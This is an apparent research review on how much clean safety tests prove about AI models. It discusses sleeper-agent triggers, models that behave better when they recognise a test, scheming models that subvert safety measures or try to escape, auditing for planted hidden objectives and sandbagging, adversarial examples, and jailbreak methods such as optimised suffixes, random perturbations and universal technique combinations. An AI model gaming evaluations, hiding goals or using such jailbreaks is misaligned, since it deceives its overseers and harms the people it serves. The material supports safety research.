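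So a failure can appear isolated in a model's answers even though it shows up in the activations on nearby prompts, but the effect was uneven. In a model that responded to racist prompts with sexist remarks, near-misses were only about half a standard deviation above average, which would be easy to overlook. The researchers had also added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers to the test set, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. Failures would be harder to detect with a less suitable collection.

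Another approach is to detect the bad behaviour as it begins. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers trained on activations could detect when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. The classifiers rated a randomly chosen moment of this kind above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. This could protect users even if nobody knows the trigger. But before release, when nobody has used the trigger yet, the classifier may have nothing to detect.

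These methods do not refute the narrow claim that failures can escape any behavioural test, because they use weights, activations or memorised training data as well as the model's behaviour. But they weaken the more pessimistic conclusion that developers have no way to find a trained-in trigger.

### Models that recognise tests

A system that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made. Cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

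It isn't obvious whether models behave better or worse in evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions changed the results in opposite directions.

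For these models, clean test results would if anything have understated how well they behaved in use. But another experiment found the effect that sceptics fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single task. Still, it suggests that developers can't assume the effect of test recognition in one model will be the same in the next.

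### How strong the evidence would have to be

Few people would demand certainty before releasing a model, so the practical question is how much a clean result should reassure them. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* tries to answer this question for "scheming" models, which are badly misaligned and try to subvert their developers' safety measures.

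In Redwood's example, the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and wants a procedure that would block 95% of scheming models and only 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 would be scheming, and 10 of those (1% of the total) would pass. Of the 800 sound models, 720 would pass. A model that passes would therefore have a 10 in 730 chance of scheming, or about 1.4%.

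A sound model passes with probability 0.90 and a scheming one with probability 0.05, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 18, which Redwood rounds to 20. (Reducing the chance that a passing model is scheming to exactly 1% would take a ratio of about 25.) A procedure that is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model, as in Kaur's example, has a ratio of only 9. Redwood thinks behavioural red-teaming might achieve a ratio of 2 and would struggle to reach 10.

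| Likelihood ratio of a pass | Odds that the model is sound, starting from 4 to 1 | Remaining chance that it is scheming |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 9 | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 18 | 72 to 1 | 1.4% |
| 25 | 100 to 1 | 1.0% |

More testing may not raise the ratio. In Kaur's calculations for random prompts, each extra clean prompt multiplies the odds a little further, without limit. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the procedure cannot detect the kind of scheming model it is meant to catch. A scheming model then has at least a 10% chance of passing, however many times the developer repeats the procedure, so the ratio can never exceed 10. To reach 20, the developer must be at least 95% sure that the procedure can detect such a model, even if it never raises a false alarm. This is why Redwood says that nobody can rely on a technique that could plausibly fail.

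Redwood objects to the obvious response of searching harder, perhaps with programs that use the model's internals to find inputs that make it misbehave. It argues that models are not very robust, so a hard enough search will probably find bad behaviour in sound models too. Suppose a search finds something bad in 99% of scheming models and 90% of sound ones. A bad finding then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of scheming, which is almost no evidence. A clean result would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 10 in favour of the model being sound, but only 10% of sound models would get one.

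The developer could consider the kind of bad behaviour as well as the amount. A scheming model might act coherently towards a goal, whereas a confused one might produce nonsense. But even if the model is scheming, the search may keep finding nonsense because nonsense is easier to find. If the developer searches specifically for coherent bad behaviour, even a sound model may eventually produce some. Redwood also worries that judging such results takes so much discretion that a company could report whichever conclusion it preferred.

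Redwood is much more optimistic about using red-teaming to show that a model is scheming. If a model seized an apparent chance to escape, lied about it and tried to alert other copies of itself, that would be very strong evidence of scheming. Redwood still recommends that a developer who is in a hurry but acting reasonably do some red-teaming, and put about three times as much effort into other ways of keeping a possibly scheming model under control.

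The conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief. If the developer thought there was only a 2% chance of scheming, a ratio of 2 would be enough to bring it down to about 1%. Redwood chose 20% for illustration, and clean results can't show which starting belief is right. Other evidence can, however, replace the guesses about how often testers would succeed.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

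In an auditing game, one team of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw, and other teams try to discover it without being told what it is. The flawed model serves as a positive control. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. Three of the four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as 25%.

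AISI, the British government's AI security institute, published another game in December 2025 that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. Detection was less successful this time, and access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

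The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses at that model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and each model had 16 runs per set of tools. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many different openings and had the target continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

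The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. A team that had practised only on the easiest group would have greatly overestimated its chance of finding a flaw in the hardest.

One of the 14 behaviours depended on a single condition. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It found the condition in the model's outputs, so it did not have to guess it in advance.

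The success rates can also replace Redwood's guesses. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark provides no rate of false alarms. An auditor who finds 58% of flaws misses 42%, so if there were no false alarms, a clean audit would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.42, or about 2.4. With ordinary chat it would be about 1.6. These figures are close to Redwood's estimate of 2. Microsoft's scanner had 5 misses in 41 and no false alarms, which gives a ratio of about 8, but only for planted triggers like the ones in its test. The auditing figures come from single runs by a small model, and a stronger auditor with more time would probably find more.

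These numbers apply to real models only to the extent that planted flaws resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training. Planted flaws may be harder to find, because whoever plants a trigger can choose an arbitrary phrase that ordinary training would be unlikely to single out. The accidental failures that Rahn and colleagues found, such as the one on questions in Chinese about future technology, covered whole categories of request. If most natural failures are like that, the planted-trigger experiments exaggerate the danger of a narrow hidden condition.

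Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of the model, whereas a flaw that emerges from the whole of training may be more diffuse. If so, the true likelihood ratios would be even lower.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of the company's own testing. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

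## Whether adversarial examples are isolated points or regions

A spread-out search can miss planted triggers. Whether it can also miss failures that arise from ordinary training is an empirical question, which researchers have studied longest in image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows. An image is a list of pixel values, so the distance between two images can be defined as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.

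### Pockets near every image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and pick a wrong label.
2. Find the change *r* that minimises *c*|*r*| + loss, where the loss is low if the network is confident in the wrong label. Keep every pixel between 0 and 1.
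3. Repeat with other values of *c*, which sets how heavily size counts, to find a small change that still produces the wrong label.

Step 2 used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the slope of the function it is minimising. It succeeded on every image and every network tested. On AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the changes averaged 0.0065 per pixel, too small to see.

Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel made one network misclassify every digit. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the same digits, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3%. At a noise level of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly. A tester who tried only noisy copies would have concluded that the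 network was very robust.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the usual smoothness assumption fails for deep networks, even very close to training images. They described the failures as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling around an image. The paper compares these failures to the rational numbers to explain how an accurate network could fail so close to every image. Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a real number drawn at random is almost never rational. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not deeply understand how often such failures occur.

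The comparison can't be literally true, because these networks compute continuous functions. If the wrong label beats the right one by any margin, a small enough further change to the image won't reverse the result. Every failing image is therefore surrounded by at least a tiny ball of other failing images, and (ties aside) every correctly classified image by a ball of correct ones. The size of the failing regions remains to be settled.

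One of the 2013 experiments suggested that the regions containing adversarial examples were not tiny. The researchers enlarged each adversarial change from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, without searching for a new one. Every resulting example still fooled the network it was made for. Enlarging the changes also raised another network's error rate on these examples from 5.9% to 43%, although that network was trained on a different half of the data. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to share failures that existed only at exact points.

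The same paper illustrates how little a Lipschitz constant can guarantee here. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change in its input. The eight limits multiply to about 790,000. If the right label led by 10 points, the covering argument would guarantee that label only within a distance of roughly 0.00001. The researchers stress that these are upper limits, and a high limit doesn't prove that nearby failures exist.

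### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks fail in this way because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. Suppose it answers "cat" if the total is positive, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The best attack lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one. The total then falls by

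ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = ε*mn*,

where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average size of a weight. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the effects would cancel. With weights of equal size, the total would typically move by only ε*m*√*n*. The deliberate change is √*n* times as effective, so its advantage grows with the size of the image.

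For example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each pixel has a weight of +1 or −1, and the weighted total is 20. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 100, so the classifier no longer labels the image a cat. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 1.

The failures in this example fill the entire region on the far side of a flat boundary, so they are not isolated points. The attacker doesn't need to get every pixel right. If 60% of the changes go the harmful way and 40% go the other way, the total still falls by 20. But if a coin toss decided the direction of each of the 10,000 changes, the chance of getting at least 60% right would be less than one in 10⁸⁸. Someone who samples at random could therefore mistake an enormous region for a small pocket.

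Neural networks are nonlinear overall, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried an attack that treats the network as linear. It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes all the pixels by the same amount in one step. When they changed each MNIST pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, one deep network got 89.4% of the digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such a crude attack would be unlikely to work if failures occurred only at isolated points.

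They also moved an image further and further along the direction of attack and found that the wrong labels filled unbroken stretches of the line. This is good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets, although one line through a 784-dimensional space reveals little about the other directions.

If linearity causes adversarial examples, that would also explain why networks share failures, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar weights. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. By the same measure, the deep network agreed with a radial-basis network, which is less linear, only 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

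Random noise helped almost as little in training as it had in testing. Networks trained on randomly altered digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits. Training on adversarial digits cut the error rate to 17.9%.

### Predicting the nearest failure from random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows how testers can use the failures they find by chance to estimate the distance from an image to the nearest failure, if the decision boundary near the image is roughly flat.

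Suppose the failures fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance *d* from the original image. Testers add random noise to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. However many pixels there are, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ. A noisy copy fails if this part exceeds *d*. Write Φ(*t*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. The error rate μ is then Φ(−*d*/σ), and solving for *d* gives

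*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If σ is 0.1 and 1% of noisy copies fail, the nearest failure is at a distance of 0.23, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The typical length of the noise is σ√*n*, which is 5.54 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (*n* = 3,072). The nearest failure is therefore about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, the typical noise length would be only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest failure.

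Ford and colleagues compared this formula with real networks that classify small images and photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of copies failed, then searched for the nearest failure by taking repeated small steps in the direction that increased the network's error. Most images fell close to the formula's prediction. The main deviation was in a network trained on adversarial examples, whose nearest failures were further away than predicted. (The search may miss the nearest failure, so the measured distances could all be somewhat too large.)

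They also drew two-dimensional slices through an original image, a failure found by noise and a failure found by search. In many slices, both failures lay in one connected region with a fairly straight edge. Adding noise with a typical length of 31.4 to a photograph of a panda produced the label "miniature poodle" one time in a thousand. The formula predicted a failure at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024, so knowing about one failure region didn't reveal how close another was.

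The formula also shows what testers can conclude if no noisy copy fails. The table gives the number of copies they would need to test, with no failures, to be 95% confident that the boundary is farther away than the stated distance, assuming σ = 0.1 and a half-space of failures.

| Distance to rule out | Chance that one noisy copy fails | Copies needed without a failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 16% | 18 |
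| 0.3 | 0.13% | about 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 10 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | about 4 × 10²³ |

A distance of 1 is still a small change for a 32-by-32 colour image, less than 2% of the brightness range per pixel. Ruling out a failure half-space at that distance would take about 12 million years at a billion noisy copies a second. A half-space is also the easiest convex failure region for noise to hit at a given distance. Any convex region whose nearest point is at distance 1 fits inside a half-space at that distance, so noise hits the region no more often than the half-space, and usually far less often.

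Testers could use stronger noise. At σ = 0.5, 2.3% of copies would fall beyond a boundary at distance 1, so about 130 copies without a failure would be enough. But testers are unlikely to get that result. One of Ford and colleagues' networks misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images at σ = 0.15, even though they had trained it on noise of that strength.

### What geometry guarantees

The half-space formula describes experimental results, while the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a theorem that applies to failure sets of any shape. If a fraction μ of noisy copies fail, and μ is less than one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A half-space reaches this limit exactly. So if 1% of copies fail at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within about 0.23 of a failure, regardless of the network's internals.

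The theorem covers noisy copies but not the original image. It is mathematically possible for a classifier to fail on every image more than 5.7 away from the original and on none closer. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fail, and the typical noisy copy would be about 0.16 from a failure, as the theorem requires. The original, however, would be 5.7 from the nearest failure. Ford and colleagues' measurements show that the networks they tested weren't like this.

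### Twenty million tests without an error

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues chose a task simple enough to study exactly. Their networks had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million more, 10 million from each sphere.

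They then searched for failures by moving points around on the spheres, so that every point they tried was a legitimate input. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest failure they could find was 0.18 away on average. Among 10,000 random points they drew on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Random tests leave large gaps in 500 dimensions, and adding more tests barely helps. Placing a test within 0.18 of every point on the inner sphere would take more than 10³⁷⁰ tests.

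Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for the spheres, similar to the one for noise. However the failures are arranged, an error rate of μ means the average distance to the nearest failure is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√*n*. Ten million tests on the inner sphere without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 3 in 10 million, and at that rate the limit is 0.22. An average distance of even 0.45 would require an error rate below one in 10²³.

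A simpler network in the same paper shows how so many tests can miss a region of errors. It rotates the point, squares each of the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by its own weight and adds them up. If the total exceeds 1, it classifies the point as being on the outer sphere. It classifies every point correctly if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside that range, but the network made no errors on 20 million random points. The researchers estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. Errors are so rare because the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out on a typical point.

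Suppose, to simplify, that one weight is 1.2 and the rest are 0.8. A point on the inner sphere then gets a total of 0.8 + 0.4*z*², where *z* is its coordinate along the faulty axis. The network is wrong whenever *z*² is above one half, that is, within 45 degrees of either end of that axis. On a globe, this region would cover everything north of 45°N and south of 45°S. In 500 dimensions, it covers only about one part in 10⁷⁶ of the sphere.

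This failure region is thick in every direction and has a perfectly smooth boundary, so it meets the condition that a spread-out search needs in the toy grid. The search still has no realistic chance of finding it, because in so many dimensions even a very wide region fills a negligible share of the space. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues searched for failures and found none.

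Nearby failures were avoidable on this task. With unlimited training data, the simple network learned weights that were all in the right range. But when another copy was started from correct weights and trained further, its average performance improved while its worst-case performance got worse, and failures appeared within 1,000 steps. Training rewarded confidence on typical points, which did little to keep every weight in range.

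### Real images

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem doesn't carry over to them directly. Using MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of failures that contained 1% of the digits but was at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. The failures of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry would therefore have allowed a far more robust network than the one training produced.

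Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested the assumption behind a family of theorems that say adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions. The theorems require each class of images to be spread widely through the space of possible images. The researchers measured the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that held all the images of one class. As the resolution increased, the box's share of the space shrank at least exponentially. For classes packed this tightly, one of the best-known theorems guarantees only that the chance of a nearby failure is at least some negative number, which is no guarantee at all. (To have enough images for the measurement, they had to add many altered copies of each one.)

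Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 networks trained on images of seeds, images of food and computer-generated images at four resolutions, and report that attacks consistently became easier as the resolution rose. For one adversarially trained network, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of seed images fell about thirtyfold between 64-by-64 and 400-by-400 images. This average is the right measure of how visible a change is, but the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total distance to a failure rose slightly. They leave open whether attacks became easier because of geometry, the images or the design of the networks.

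Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured these regions most directly, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 small colour images, they found the direction in which the boundary with another label was closest. They then searched at right angles to that direction for the next closest boundary, then at right angles to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. To test the space between these directions, they sampled 100 random mixtures of them and measured how far the image could move along each before its label changed.

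As Paiton and colleagues added directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. The boundary usually stayed close in mixtures of these directions, although in a few cases it was much further away. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes to the input were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. Paiton and colleagues conclude that these results contradict the ideas that adversarial examples are isolated and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it, and the training method affected the boundary much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

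Fifty directions is a lot for an isolated pocket to span, but it is a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions of the image. The researchers stopped at 50 because of limited computing power. They also had to discard up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network because those mixtures led outside the range of valid pixel values. Still, the result fits the difference that Szegedy and colleagues found between random and deliberate changes. A random change has only about an eighth of its length within any given set of 50 directions, and it lies mostly along other directions, where the boundary may be far away.

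### A region that self-play missed

The failures described so far all lay close to inputs the network handled correctly. Go programs have a weakness that is better described as a whole kind of position they never learned to judge. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

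Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to end games too early. After they blocked that method, a second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The second attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate drops only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move.

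This weakness doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The strategy also worked when the bot had a nine-stone head start. The attacking program also won 6.1% of games against one program it had never trained on and 3.5% against another.

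So the failures formed a broad region, and KataGo behaved consistently enough within it for a person to exploit. The coverage assumption failed. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. KataGo's training games were also a very large search for winning strategies, but KataGo played both sides and had not learned to attack a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. They had ruled out the possibility that the weakness was specific to KataGo's kind of network by building a strong Go program with a vision transformer instead. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games.

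Training KataGo on positions with rings did not remove the weakness, which suggests that coverage was not the whole problem. KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from such positions, and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. It still captured rings, but their shapes were slightly different.

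Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against it, again by capturing a ring. This attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions, but another attacker won 42% of games against a defender that searched far more positions.

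The different rings look much the same to people and are equally easy for them to defend against, but the defenders' skill did not carry over smoothly from one to the next. The original weakness was a gap in coverage. After the repairs, smoothness failed too, at least for the kind of similarity that a human tester would use to group positions. A defender's success on one ring was poor evidence of how it would do on the next, and its success against all the old attackers was poor evidence of how it would do against a new one.

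### What survives of smoothness and coverage

Szegedy and colleagues' result still contradicts the strong form of smoothness, in which a correct answer on one input guarantees correct answers on every input that looks the same to a person. The later experiments overturned their view that the failures are scattered pockets. In ordinary image classifiers, failures fill connected regions, often with fairly flat edges, as the weaker smoothness premise requires.

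The spheres example shows that this premise isn't enough to make a spread-out search over raw pixels work, because no feasible number of tests can close the gaps between test points in hundreds of dimensions. The sampling bound still holds, since the network that passed 20 million tests did have a tiny error rate on random points.

Adversarial search is effective when adversarial examples form regions, because an attacker can follow the gradient to the boundary, often in one step. If the search is working properly, its failure is therefore much stronger evidence of safety than an equal number of unsuccessful random samples.

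An attack's failure doesn't always mean that there are no failures near the input. Several published defences for image classifiers seemed to stop attacks but had only flattened the gradient that the attacks followed, leaving the failures in place. Ford and colleagues tested several of these defended networks with random noise and found that they did no better than undefended ones. Moving the failures farther away should have made errors in noise rarer, so the noise test would have exposed the problem without a better attack.

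That check relies on roughly flat boundaries, and Ford and colleagues found an exception. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes but classified only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, so the defence would have looked harmful if judged by noise alone. The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

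## What shape failures take in language models, and how clean results have held up

The experiments on images measured distance by comparing pixels. Prompts have no equally natural measure of distance. Two prompts with nearly the same spelling can be about different things, while a question and its Finnish translation share no words but should get the same answer. Failures may therefore form a solid region when testers group prompts by meaning but scattered points when they group them by spelling, or the other way round.

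### Prompts with no close neighbours

A language model processes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Each prompt has about two million neighbours that differ from it by one token. Even if a pass on one prompt guaranteed a pass on all its neighbours, testers would need at least 5 × 10⁹³ tests to cover every prompt. If it guaranteed a pass on every prompt that differed in up to ten tokens, they would still need at least 5 × 10⁴⁴. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish that no ordinary user would type, but an attacker's program might generate them.

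Every failing image has at least a tiny ball of failing images around it, but a prompt can fail while all two million of its neighbours pass. (The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and its output varies continuously with those numbers. But the ball around a failing prompt in that space may contain no other real prompt.) Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable shifts in a model's behaviour. Paiton and colleagues searched at right angles to changes to an image, but there is no obvious way to do this with a change of wording.

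Testers can still check for clusters by local search, as in the toy grid. If failures cluster under a given kind of small change, making that change to a failing prompt will produce failures much more often than making it to a passing one.

### Thin in one direction and long in another

A *jailbreak* is a way of presenting a request so that a model gives harmful help it would otherwise refuse. The best evidence that failures can be isolated comes from computer-generated jailbreaks. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for a short string, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. According to Nasr and colleagues, the program makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find a 20-token string. When Robey and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the characters in such strings, the altered strings worked less than 1% of the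 time on the two models they tested.

These failures are close to isolated points in terms of spelling, since a small change to the string usually ended the failure, but they often persisted when the request was completely different, or even the model. Zou and colleagues had optimised their strings to work with many different requests, and the strings also worked on commercial models that had played no part in the search, though rarely on one of them, Claude 2. Ammann and Knight found similar failure regions in ordinary software, extremely thin in at least one direction. A tester who varies only the requests will never find the failure, even though an attacker who has the string can use it on many requests.

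Newer models show the same kind of transfer. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and it refused every one. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the model's predecessor. It needed no changes and about 15 minutes of effort, and it succeeded on 100% of the requests. Two jailbreaks of their own, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded on 99.6%. The first result was clean only because every request was direct. The failure was far from an isolated point, since it covered every domain tested and carried over from one version of the model to the next.

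### Random changes and repeated attempts

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how successful an unskilled attacker could be. They made 25 copies of each of 450 harmful requests, randomly altered a few characters in each copy, and sent the copies to 17 models, most of them small. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the answers. On models with safety training, the share of requests that succeeded rose by as much as 11 to 21 percentage points. Because the program judging the answers made mistakes, Vega and colleagues counted a request as successful only if the share of harmful answers among its 25 copies passed a threshold, which they set with the help of human labels.

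Random noise did little harm to image classifiers, but here random changes were enough to find failures close to prompts that the models had refused. Failures are therefore fairly common around many requests. This doesn't show whether they form regions, because random typing errors, like random draws in the toy grid, find clustered failures as often as scattered ones.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues extended this approach to 10,000 altered versions of each request and got harmful answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate climbed gradually over several orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. It would have climbed much more abruptly if all requests were equally vulnerable. For example, if one in 1,000 versions of every request got a harmful answer, 100 attempts per request would succeed on about 10% of requests, and 5,000 would succeed on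 more than 99%. The gradual climb suggests that failures are far denser around some requests than others, so a tester who has tried thousands of versions of one request has learned little about other requests.

Some failures are so broad that they are hard to miss. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. A tester who sampled 20 answers to these questions would have had about a 99% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. But when the training data included insecure code only alongside a planted trigger, the model misbehaved broadly only when the trigger was present. Narrow training of this kind can therefore produce a broad failure or one hidden behind a trigger, depending on the training examples.

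### A map of techniques

Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI came closer to mapping a failure set in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They described attacks by technique instead of by wording, and collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, that combine into more than 100 million attacks. They then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer, without adapting either set to the models' answers.

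They were looking for *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that work on most of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

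| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations worked about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Experience would not have helped if the working combinations were scattered without pattern among the 100 million, so they must share features that a person can recognise. Failures therefore cluster on this map, even though the prompts themselves may look very different. Some building blocks raised success rates in every domain on both of the weaker models, while others helped in some domains and hurt in others.

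Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert sharpened attacks on the same weak points that random search had exposed. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of the expert and random attacks across ten combinations of model and domain. This shows that both sets of attacks tended to succeed more often on the same combinations, but not that they found the same failures. Both sets also used the same 67 building blocks, so the expert had little opportunity to find a different kind of weakness.

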